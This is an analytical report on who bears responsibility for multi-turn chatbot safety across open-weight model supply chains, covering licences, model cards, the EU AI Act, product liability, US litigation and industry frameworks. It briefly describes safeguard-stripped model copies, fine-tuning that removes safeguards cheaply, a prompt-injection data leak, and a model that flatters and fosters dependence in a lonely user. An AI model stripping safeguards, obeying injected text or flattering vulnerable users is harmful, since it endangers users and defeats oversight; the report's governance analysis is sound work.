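| Kimi K3 | Larger hosts need an agreement | Not reported | None reported |
| Mistral Large 4 | Model hosts need a separate licence | Include the licence notice | None for ordinary products |
| Amazon Ergo | Fraud, cyberattacks, bypassing safeguards and others | Include the licence | Oversight, testing and user notices for consequential decisions |

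The entries for Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen describe terms from early 2026, and newer versions of these models may have different terms. The terms for Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion also disclaim warranties, much as the Apache licence does.

None of the terms that Chae and colleagues and KIberblick describe covers how a model behaves over a long conversation, so a builder could comply with all of them without testing the model past its first reply.

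Licence terms can change from one version of a model to the next. Mistral AI released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 but wrote its own licence for Large 4. It released the coding model Devstral 2 under a "modified MIT license" that, VentureBeat reported, excluded any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A builder therefore has to check the terms of the exact version it downloads. A builder that rents the model from a cloud provider also has to check, because the provider's standard contract does not override the developer's restrictions, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

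### What 500 model cards contain

Chae and colleagues also examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They recorded each model's licence, checked whether its documentation mentioned a use policy, and searched its model card for words related to safety.

| Finding | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Has safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
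| Has an explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Uses a permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Has an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The researchers found use policies for 21.2 per cent of the 500 models, but they did not count Qwen's policy because neither its model cards nor its licences mention it. Qwen accounted for 96 of the models, so including them would have raised the share to 40.4 per cent. Leaving them out was reasonable, since a builder who read everything on the download page would not have learned that the policy existed. The 21.2 per cent is therefore the share of models whose card or licence mentions a use policy, which is smaller than the share that have one.

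The figures for safety content are less reliable. The researchers took their search words from 12 categories of risk in guidance by the US standards agency NIST, and the 75.2 per cent is apparently the share of cards that contain at least one of them. Some of the words are very common. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's "coding capabilities" would count as mentioning such dangers. This may help explain why 256 models were counted as mentioning them. Similarly, "availability" counts as a mention of information security.

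The search could also miss useful warnings. The wellbeing company most needed to read "We tested no conversation longer than 20 turns", a sentence that contains none of the words on the list. The list also has no entry for suicide, sycophancy or multi-turn conversation, though it includes words for over-reliance on AI. The study therefore can't show how many cards discuss long conversations.

Its comparison between developers is more informative, because the same common words would inflate every developer's count. Meta's and Google's cards contained more of the words, and Qwen's contained fewer. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how many of the words its card contained, so these data give builders no reason to assume that a widely used model is properly documented.

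Chae and colleagues also criticise many of the cards for warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test, a failure or the conditions under which safety gets worse, such as gradual escalation over several turns. A general warning like this protects the developer from complaints more than it helps a builder decide how long to let a chat run.

Newer release announcements can be more specific and still leave out conversational safety. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate the company measured among open models. This figure would be useful to a bank worried about hackers, but a company building a wellbeing app would learn very little from it.

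### Why use policies are hard to enforce

If a company breaks a base model's use policy, the developer can stop it through the courts only if the company has violated one of the developer's legal rights. There are two main candidates for that right.

One way to enforce licence conditions is through copyright, which a US appeals court accepted for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Someone who ignores the conditions is copying without permission, so the owner doesn't have to prove that they agreed to a contract. But Chae and colleagues doubt that this works for AI models. Copyright protects human authorship, and weights are numbers produced by an automated training process. No court has settled the question. If copyright doesn't protect weights, people may not need the developer's permission to copy them, and the conditions attached to that permission would be much harder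 to enforce.

The other is contract, which requires agreement. US courts are reluctant to bind people to terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had linked to on its pages, because he had no proper notice of them. A use policy that appears only on a developer's own website is in an even weaker position. Some developers try to solve this in the wording of their licences. The Mistral Research License, which Mistral AI has used for several models, treats accessing or using a model as acceptance, wherever the person got the copy, but a court might not agree. Meta has done better with Llama by making people accept the terms before they can download the weights, but this secures agreement only from the first person in the chain.

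A use policy can also conflict with the model's licence. Most Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, which gives everyone a broad and irrevocable right to use them, but a separate Qwen policy forbids some uses. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence would often override the policy, because Apache's conditions for passing on a work don't include a ban on particular uses. They also cite Section 9 of Apache 2.0 as making acceptance unnecessary, although that section is about offering warranties to others. Their argument holds up without it, because a developer that has told everyone they may use a model for any purpose will struggle to persuade a judge that it meant something narrower.

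The developer of downloaded weights receives no usage data, so it can do little to enforce even a binding policy unless somebody else reports a violation. It then still has to work out who is responsible and perhaps sue in another country. Ending the offender's licence would not disable the copy they already have. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use despite an explicit ban in the licence.

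Use policies still have some effect. An established company with a legal department will usually follow terms it has agreed to, and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove a model that violates them without going to court. A policy can also influence a model before anyone downloads it. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers train their models on human feedback partly to prevent output that would break their policies. The risks that Meta aimed to reduce in Llama 2, such as self-harm and unqualified medical advice, correspond to the uses its policy prohibited.

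This link between policy and training may matter more for the wellbeing app than any lawsuit. If developers train against the harms on their lists, unlisted harms are likely to get less attention. Encouraging a lonely person to rely on a chatbot isn't obviously illegal or deceptive, and it becomes harmful only through repetition, so it is easy to leave off the list.

### When someone uploads a modified copy

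The wellbeing company got its model from a fine-tuner, so it probably never visited the base model developer's page. Suppose the developer had forbidden medical advice and required everyone to pass the ban on. The fine-tuner uploads its supportive version to Hugging Face, fills in the licence field, and writes a new model card. If the fine-tuner enters "MIT" as the licence, the company will reasonably believe it may use the model for anything.

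The fine-tuner cannot give away rights it doesn't have, so the ban may still apply to the company in principle. DeepSeek's smaller "distilled" models are an example of how terms can accumulate. DeepSeek made them by training other developers' models on its own model's output, and Chae and colleagues note that they are subject to both an MIT licence and the original base models' terms. But the ban would be difficult to enforce against a company that has never seen it, for the same reasons as any hidden policy.

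The page for a converted model sometimes still names the original licence, which at least tells people which terms to look for. Unsloth, a company that converts models into formats for smaller machines, has uploaded a version of Meta's new model as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, and its page lists the licence as "muse-model-license". In other cases, the modification itself breaks the rules. One day after Amazon released Ergo, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards deliberately bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face, and that anyone who used them would be violating the licence.

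Safety warnings are easier to lose than restrictions. Apache 2.0 requires people to pass on the licence and certain notices, but not the model card. A fine-tuner can therefore delete a warning about long conversations and still comply with the licence. Fine-tuning might also make the warning inaccurate, so copying the old card unchanged could mislead the company as badly as deleting it.

Apache 2.0 lets fine-tuners put additional or different terms on their own modified versions. A careful fine-tuner could therefore start from an unrestricted model and require anyone using its version in a wellbeing product to test long conversations first. The fine-tuner would find this as hard to enforce as a base model developer would, but it is closer to the product and more likely to know which conditions make sense.

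### Safety cards and a rewritten licence

Chae and colleagues propose that developers publish a standard "safety card", use a common acceptable use policy, and attach both to a licence written for open weights.

The safety card starts with a model's history: which model it came from, whether another model generated its training data, and who or what judged its replies during training. This would help a fine-tuner or builder guess which habits the model may have inherited. The developer then reports how the model behaved in tests, including a table with rows for direct harmful requests, indirect requests, role-play, "multi-turn escalation" and attempts to defeat the safeguards. The developer also gives the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the results.

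This is an improvement on a general disclaimer, and a separate part of the card covers whether the model responds supportively to people in crisis and suggests emergency help. But the multi-turn row is in a table about harmful instructions and misuse, so a developer would naturally fill it in with results from simulated attackers. The card has no field for how long the test conversations were, or for whether replies to an honest but unhappy user get worse over time. A developer could report that a model resists gradual escalation after testing it for only five turns. Adding fields for the longest conversation tested and for safety at several points in a conversation would fix much of this with little extra work.

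Under the template, anyone who publishes a modified model is instructed to update or replace the card and advised to check whether safety has declined, even after changes that seem minor. The proposed licence, a rewritten Apache 2.0, requires them to state in the model card that they changed the model and to pass on the original card's attribution notices, but not to pass on the safety findings or test the new version.

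The researchers adopt Meta's use policy for Llama 4 and make it part of the licence, which removes the conflict that Qwen's models have. The licensor could end the licence of anyone who seriously violated the policy. The new licence also covers "other rights" besides copyright, in case copyright doesn't protect weights. But broader wording can't create a right the developer lacks or prove that a builder far down the chain agreed to the licence. It would help more if platforms required people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, as the researchers suggest they could.

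The rewritten licence also shifts risk to the person using the model, who becomes "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model and its output are suitable. It extends the "as is" disclaimer to the output. It adds no duty for the developer to test anything, and the researchers only recommend the safety card. Under these terms, the wellbeing company would take on more explicit responsibility without gaining a right to better information.

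Chae and colleagues expect some objections. Compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail because people don't read them. They reply that builders are more technically capable than consumers. That is true of many builders, but perhaps not of a company with a few employees facing a form several pages long. Developers may also choose tests that make their models look good. Outside audits could help, and so could builders who publish their own results when a model does worse than its card suggests.

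### The open-source objection

The most principled objection is to having any use restrictions at all. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that restrict use in a particular field. So a licence that forbids using a model for medical advice, for example, is not open source, even if there is a good reason for the restriction.

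This rule has practical arguments in its favour. People who combine several components need to know that they may use the result, and each added list of forbidden uses makes that harder to work out. Broad bans also restrict good projects. The Stable Diffusion licence's ban would make it hard for a clinic to use a model for medical advice, even if doctors checked every answer. A ban also lets one company decide what everyone else may do. According to Chae and colleagues, Klyman accepts restrictions on conduct only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong.

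Supporters of restrictions can answer that software licences were developed for tools that mostly did what their users told them, and that a model able to help with weapons should be treated differently. Chae and colleagues take roughly this view. It is persuasive for uses that almost everyone condemns, such as fraud, because a developer loses little by forbidding them, even if it rarely catches anyone.

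The case for banning a whole field of use is much less persuasive for emotional support. Most people would not want to outlaw wellbeing apps, and some users benefit from them. The problem in the 80-message chat was that nobody had checked how the app behaved late in a conversation. A ban would solve that only by removing the good apps as well. Disclosure avoids this difficulty, because a developer can publish the length of the longest conversation it tested without restricting what anybody may do with the model. It can do this under Apache 2.0, MIT or any other open-source licence.

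## How legislation and courts assign duties between suppliers and deployers

A licence mostly sets terms between a model's supplier and the companies that use the model. Legislation can impose duties that no licence mentions, and a court can order a supplier to compensate a user who never agreed to those terms. The European Union, the United States and China each have rules of this kind, but only some of those rules cover harm that builds up over a long conversation.

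### Who is who under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both models and the products built on them, which it calls AI systems. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the provider of a model or system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes.

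Under the Act, the wellbeing company is the provider of an AI system, although most people would say it deploys a chatbot. A clinic that offered the app to its patients would be a deployer.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, the provider of a model in an online repository is the developer that uploaded it, rather than the repository's owner. If a developer outside Europe clearly forbids people to distribute or use its model in the EU, whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. A small company that overlooks this restriction in a licence could therefore take on a developer's duties.

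The fine-tuner of the wellbeing model probably has no role, because it published a model rather than a finished system and used far less training compute than the Commission's one-third threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a "regulatory blind spot", because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties that bear on the conversation |
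|---|---|---|
| Base model developer | Model provider | Documentation for builders, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Fine-tuner | Usually none | None |
| Guardrail vendor | Component supplier | A written agreement, but only if the product is high-risk |
| Wellbeing company | System provider | Making sure users know they are talking to AI |
| Clinic offering the app | Deployer | Supporting its staff's understanding of AI |
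| User | None, because the use is personal | None |

The company's own duties are light because the app is probably not "high-risk". That category includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and credit, but not emotional support. The Act also bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, but that ban would be difficult to apply to a model that gradually becomes too reassuring without anyone intending it.

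### What builders are entitled to know

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Training the wellbeing app's base model took 7.2 × 10²³, so it would qualify.

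The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to give builders enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A provider that knows its model becomes less safe after 40 replies should arguably disclose this as a limitation. But the minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's size, licence, acceptable use policy and maximum input length, and doesn't mention safety tests. A provider could therefore tell the wellbeing company the maximum input length without disclosing how the model behaves late in a long conversation.

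The provider must also document its tests and their results and give both to the authorities on request, but the company building the app has no clear right to see the results.

Many open-weight developers don't have to prepare either document. The Act exempts a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Such a provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A builder who uses an Apache 2.0 model may therefore be entitled to less information than a customer of a closed model.

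Under the Commission's guidelines, a downloadable model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence requires a separate agreement for particular commercial uses or above a certain number of users. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 would probably not qualify because of their terms for hosts. A developer can keep the exemption while placing proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights.

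A model with "systemic risk" also loses the exemption. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as the wellbeing app's base model needed. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health.

These duties may not cover a model that makes millions of lonely people dependent on it. Systemic risk includes effects on public health, but the definition requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and much smaller ones can also become too agreeable in long conversations. The developer of a small model would have no such duty, and the developer of a large one could argue that the problem is not specific to its model's advanced abilities.

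### Component suppliers after the 2026 amendments

The strongest duties between companies are in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which applies only to high-risk systems. A company that builds such a system must agree in writing with each component supplier on the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide.

Lawmakers changed this article in 2026. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April that they planned to extend the duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds "AI model" to the list of things suppliers provide and allows fines for breaches. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components don't need an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. It might therefore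 exempt the maker of a free guardrail but not the developer of a free chatbot model.

It is hard to see how this would work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer may not know that the builder of a high-risk system exists, let alone have signed an agreement with it. A standard document attached to the download might be enough, but the article is unclear on this.

Article 25 also covers a company that changes the purpose of someone else's product. If a clinic turned the wellbeing app into a certified medical device for treating depression, the clinic could become the provider of a high-risk system. The wellbeing company would then have to tell the clinic about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing, unless the company had clearly specified that its app must not be turned into a high-risk system.

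None of these rules are in force yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deadlines moved mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

Supervision is also divided. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, has the Commission's AI Office supervise most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Commission would supervise the wellbeing app's base model, and a national authority would supervise the app itself. A failure that depended on both would involve two regulators as well as two or more companies.

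### Who would pay under the new product liability rules

The AI Act lets regulators impose fines but does not itself compensate injured users. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, gives people a right to compensation. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers earlier products.

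Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws by August 2026, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others had only published bills.

The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It also counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to the text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, a collection of legislation. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so the injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

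Suppose the woman who used the wellbeing app kept returning to it for months, stopped seeing her friends and developed depression that her doctor attributed partly to the app. The directive covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised, so her illness could qualify, though a single night of distress probably would not.

She would not have to identify a single harmful reply. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A court could decide that a product for lonely people should remain safe over months of late-night use. It could also order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refused. If technical complexity made her case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume the defect or its link to her illness once she showed it was likely. Businesses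 are uneasy about these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked for guidance on them.

The wellbeing company is the obvious defendant, but EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the directive also covers component makers.

| Party | Why it might have to pay | Its best defence |
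|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing company | It made the finished product | The app was as safe as users could expect, or did not cause the illness |
| Fine-tuner | It supplied a defective component, or substantially modified the base model | It was not acting commercially |
| Base model developer | The model was already defective at release | The defect arose later, or from the design of the app |
| Guardrail vendor | The guardrail was defective | The company sent it only the latest message |
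| Inference host | Its service was defective, for example because it ran a faulty compressed version | It ran the intended model correctly |

If several parties are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and they then divide the cost among themselves. This matters if the wellbeing company is small and has no money. The "as is" clause in a supplier's licence can't defeat the claim, though it may make it harder for the company to recover its losses from that supplier.

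The most important exemption is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model is probably exempt, but a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid hosting is harder to classify. When a supplier is exempt, the company that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so the exemption doesn't reduce what the user can claim.

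It is also unclear who is liable for changes made after release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product left its control. But the directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if it authorised or consented to the change, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A claimant could therefore argue that the base model developer is liable for damage caused by a fine-tuner's changes. The developer would reply that general permission is not consent to a particular change. I expect courts to accept this reply in most cases, since otherwise releasing weights would make a company liable for work it knew nothing about.

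### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have no equivalent directive and have to apply older state law to chatbots. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. He had talked with the app's chatbots for months. She also sued the company's founders and Google, where they had worked on the technology before starting the company.

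In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions in its replies. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

That distinction would be awkward to apply to the wellbeing app. The app doesn't limit long conversations, which is plainly a matter of design. But the user's main complaint would be that it kept agreeing with her, which is both a tendency the suppliers trained into the model and something the app said.

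The judge also allowed claims against Google to proceed, including one that treated it as the maker of a component. American law commonly holds a component supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration caused the defect. Garcia had alleged that Google helped integrate its technology into the app.

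An open-weight developer usually has no such involvement in the products built on its model. The base model developer had never heard of the wellbeing company, so a claimant would need to show that the model was already defective when the developer published it. A court would also have to decide whether rules written mainly for sellers apply to a company that gives its product away. *Garcia* shows that a claimant can sue a supplier behind an app, but it is of limited help against a supplier that only published the model.

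The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case will not resolve these questions. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI does not clarify the position of a separate supplier either, because OpenAI makes both the model and the app.

### Federal bills and the debate over open weights

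The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. As introduced, it would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about their products. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contracts in which developers unreasonably limit their liability.

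The bill puts more responsibility on developers than most US state laws on companion chatbots, which focus on the operator. But a chatbot built on an open-weight model may have several developers. The base model's creator, the fine-tuner and the wellbeing company all helped design it, and a court would still have to decide whose part was defective. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

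In late 2026, the American debate has been at least as much about whether to restrict open weights as about who should pay for harm. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. A developer cannot switch off a model worldwide once it has published the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

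Gomes opposes restrictions without a supervised alternative, arguing that they push people towards unofficial channels where nobody can check what they do, and would leave many countries dependent on a few foreign cloud companies. Gomes adds that fine-tuning can damage closed models too, citing an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to remove a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

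The risk of displacement is plausible, though much of Gomes's evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees using banned chatbots rather than people who lost access to open weights. Either way, a restriction would do little for the wellbeing app, because its model is probably too small to worry anyone concerned about cyberattacks, and closed models can also fail in long conversations.

### China's guidance and its binding rules

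China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance for developers, users and others. The previous version, from September 2025, already recognised that flaws in an open-source base model can spread to the models and products built on it. This is a reason to expect more of base model developers, but the framework doesn't create a right to compensation, and it doesn't on its own give a builder a claim against a developer that ignores it.

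The binding rules for companion services are more useful to someone like the app's user, because their limits on encouraging dependence protect adults too. But the rules may not apply to the company that supplied the model.

### Which laws reach gradual harm

The table compares how far each law would help an adult harmed gradually by the wellbeing app.

| Law | Who answers first | Does it cover gradual harm? | Can it reach the suppliers? |
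|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company, as system provider | Barely, unless the app is high-risk | Mainly through documentation, often with an exemption |
| EU product liability directive | The company, as manufacturer | Yes, if it causes a recognised illness | Yes, if they acted commercially and their component was defective |
| US product liability law | Probably the company | Possibly | Possibly, but with little precedent for open weights |
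| AI LEAD Act, as introduced | Developers, probably including the company | Possibly | Yes, if their part was defective |
| China's companion rules | The service provider | Yes, including dependence | Uncertain |

Under most of these laws, the company that offers the app is the most likely to be held responsible for the whole conversation. The EU's product liability directive gives the user the best chance of compensation, because it lets a court judge the product as a whole and can make several suppliers liable for the full amount. But she can use it only after she has become ill. China's rules could require the company to act earlier, but she would depend on a regulator to enforce them.

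All of them leave a gap for the person who runs a downloaded model at home. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial companies a reason to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse. It also does little for non-commercial users acting in good faith. If a hobbyist published the model for free and the user set it up herself, the directive might leave her with nobody to sue.

### Would upstream liability stop open releases?

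The main objection to making base model developers liable is that they would stop publishing weights. A developer that earns nothing from downloads cannot raise its price to cover lawsuits. It also cannot predict every use, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk of thousands of unknown products. Large companies could keep their models closed, while universities and small developers might publish nothing. The countries Gomes describes, which cannot afford to train their own models, would lose one of their few alternatives to foreign services.

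This is a strong argument against holding a developer liable for everything people do with its model, but a weaker one against liability for a defect present at release, particularly one the developer knew about and concealed. The EU directive already protects non-commercial developers and gives component makers a defence when the finished product's design was at fault.

The objection is weaker still against a duty to disclose. The AI Act's open-source exemption rests partly on the idea that publishing a model's weights and basic information about it ensures "high levels of transparency and openness". But nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will respond to an unhappy person at the fortieth reply. The Commission accepts that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal what a model was trained on, so open-source developers must still publish a summary of their training data. The same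 reasoning would justify requiring them to publish a summary of their safety tests, including the length of the longest conversation they tested.

The EU has also adjusted a duty to suit open releases. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The provider must also respond when people get round those safeguards, but the amending regulation takes account of how the provider released the system, including as open source. A rule on long conversations could work similarly, requiring testing and disclosure before release but not repairs to copies the developer cannot reach.

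## Competing answers to who should own multi-turn safety

Most of these laws set out who is accountable once a product is on sale or somebody has been harmed, but the companies in a stack need to know before then who will test long conversations and who will monitor them. Several organisations have published frameworks for dividing this work, most of them adapted from the way cloud computing splits responsibilities between provider and customer.

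### From cloud layers to AI layers

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers. The platform runs the model, the application connects it to users, and the usage layer covers what people do with it and the rules their organisation sets. As in cloud computing, customers take on more responsibility as they move from finished products towards rented infrastructure. A customer that brings its own model to Microsoft's infrastructure has to secure the model, the data and the application.

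Microsoft's general rule assigns security responsibilities to "whoever performs the tasks". This works for a task that somebody already performs, such as patching a server. In the wellbeing app, nobody was following the conversation as a whole, so the rule doesn't assign that job to anyone.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is far more detailed, with 243 security controls spread over five roles, including model providers, application providers and customers. Its control on guardrails begins with a long list for "all actors", which includes filters, an emergency stop, continuous monitoring and a team to review whatever the guardrail flags. Each role then gets one line. In its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Alliance asks model providers to build guardrails into "training and inference pipelines". An open-weight developer can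 do this during training, but it has no access to the inference pipeline in somebody else's app. In the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the Alliance asks builders to add safety checks to the interface and let a person take over when necessary.

If every company has to set up a review team, each may assume another company's team is reading the conversations. The alliance tries to prevent this by asking them all to document who owns each control. That is reasonable for companies that negotiate with each other, but the wellbeing company has never spoken to its base model's developer.

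The Cloud Security Alliance goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does.

Partnership on AI started from open models instead of the cloud. It recommends 15 safety measures and names one or more primary actors for each. Eight measures, all meant to prevent harm, have a single primary actor, usually the base model developer. The five measures for detecting and responding to harm each have two or three primary actors. For monitoring, these are the developer and the application builder, although Partnership on AI accepts that the developer may see very little. The guidance is therefore least definite about who should act when a long conversation goes wrong.

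### CoSAI's rule of one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) tried to remove this kind of overlap in a framework it published in May 2026. The framework has five layers: the business using the AI, its information, the application, the platform and the model provider. Its central principle is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". Contributors included Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026).

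In CoSAI's main example, an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a customer service chatbot reads, and the chatbot reveals personal data. CoSAI holds the model provider responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for the filters and access limits that should have stopped the leak. The company using the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot could access.

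This division is sensible because an investigator can check each safeguard separately. If the chatbot had lacked access to the data, the attack would have failed whatever the model did. The wellbeing app has no equivalent safeguard that someone clearly failed to apply.

CoSAI's framework is also inconsistent about who is responsible when a company downloads an open model and runs it on rented infrastructure. Its general tables and its description of this arrangement name different parties.

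| Activity | Accountable in CoSAI's general tables | Accountable when a customer runs an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and moderating content | Model provider | Customer, who must supply all guardrails |
| Safety of the model | Model provider | Customer, who answers for the model's behaviour |
| Governance of training data | Model provider | Customer |

The two could be reconciled if the general tables covered only models that their developers host. CoSAI explains that duties shift with the type of service, but it doesn't limit those tables this way. Another of its tables assigns a model's built-in guardrails to the model provider even when the customer runs everything else.

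Suppose the wellbeing company runs its model itself. Under the general table, the base model developer is responsible for filtering conversations it can't see, using a guardrail it didn't choose and a threshold it can't change. The description of self-run models instead makes the wellbeing company, which has a few employees, responsible for governing training data it has never seen. Neither assignment works, because recording one company as the owner of a system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

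Assigning one accountable party to each activity is still a good rule, but the activities have to be defined more narrowly. "Content filtering" covers two activities that can each have one owner: training a model to refuse, which only the developer can do before release, and running a filter during a conversation, which only the product's operator can do.

CoSAI mentions multi-turn use once in its list of roles. It asks providers of agent platforms to manage "state in multi-turn workflows securely", where state is the information a program keeps between steps. Secure storage protects messages from tampering, but it doesn't prevent 40 increasingly unhelpful replies. The wellbeing app also doesn't use an agent platform, so the closest fit is "application safety systems", for which CoSAI makes the application developer accountable.

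CoSAI departs from its principle for the most independent agents and gives the platform provider and application developer "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. This may be a sign that responsibility for a whole system's behaviour is hard to assign to the owner of any one component.

The framework also doesn't specify what happens to a party that fails in its duty. CoSAI leaves this to the law and to contracts between suppliers and customers. That's a reasonable limit for a technical group, but the only contract between an open-weight developer and a builder is often a licence that disclaims responsibility.

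### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the "problem of many hands" in 1980, when writing about government decisions to which many officials had contributed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes in an article on AI supply chains that a computer is rarely the work of one programmer.

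The people who contribute to an AI product work for different companies. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the limit on how far along the supply chain each company can see. The paper adds that these chains often cross borders, which lets companies choose where they are regulated.

*Position is Power* (2025) applies this idea to a model's standing instructions. Several organisations may each add instructions without knowing about the others'. The paper's question is whether an organisation should answer only for its own additions or also for how they interact with the rest. Suppose the wellbeing company told its model to be warm and encouraging. The base model might then give pleasant replies, but a model that the fine-tuner had already trained to be warm could flatter users.

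Testing often misses such combinations. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that evaluations focus on models or finished applications and neglect the components between them and how they interact. Researchers also know fairly little about who supplies whom, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), so when a component has a fault, it may be hard to find all the products that contain it.

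A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, published in the legal journal Jotwell, concludes that often no single entity can legitimately be held accountable for what an algorithm produces. This is a serious objection to any rule that names one owner, but it is strongest against rules that blame one party for the result. A party can be accountable for making sure that somebody monitors the conversation without having caused everything that went wrong.

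### What a good allocation has to do

Five criteria help in choosing who should be accountable for a task: control, knowledge, the cost of prevention, the ability to pay compensation, and traceability.

Control is the first consideration in assigning responsibility because a party can't fulfill a duty it has no power to act on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have sometimes passed risk management on to end users, and that this can make it less effective when those users lack practical control. In the wellbeing app, control was split between the developer, which handled the training, and the company, which managed the conversation.

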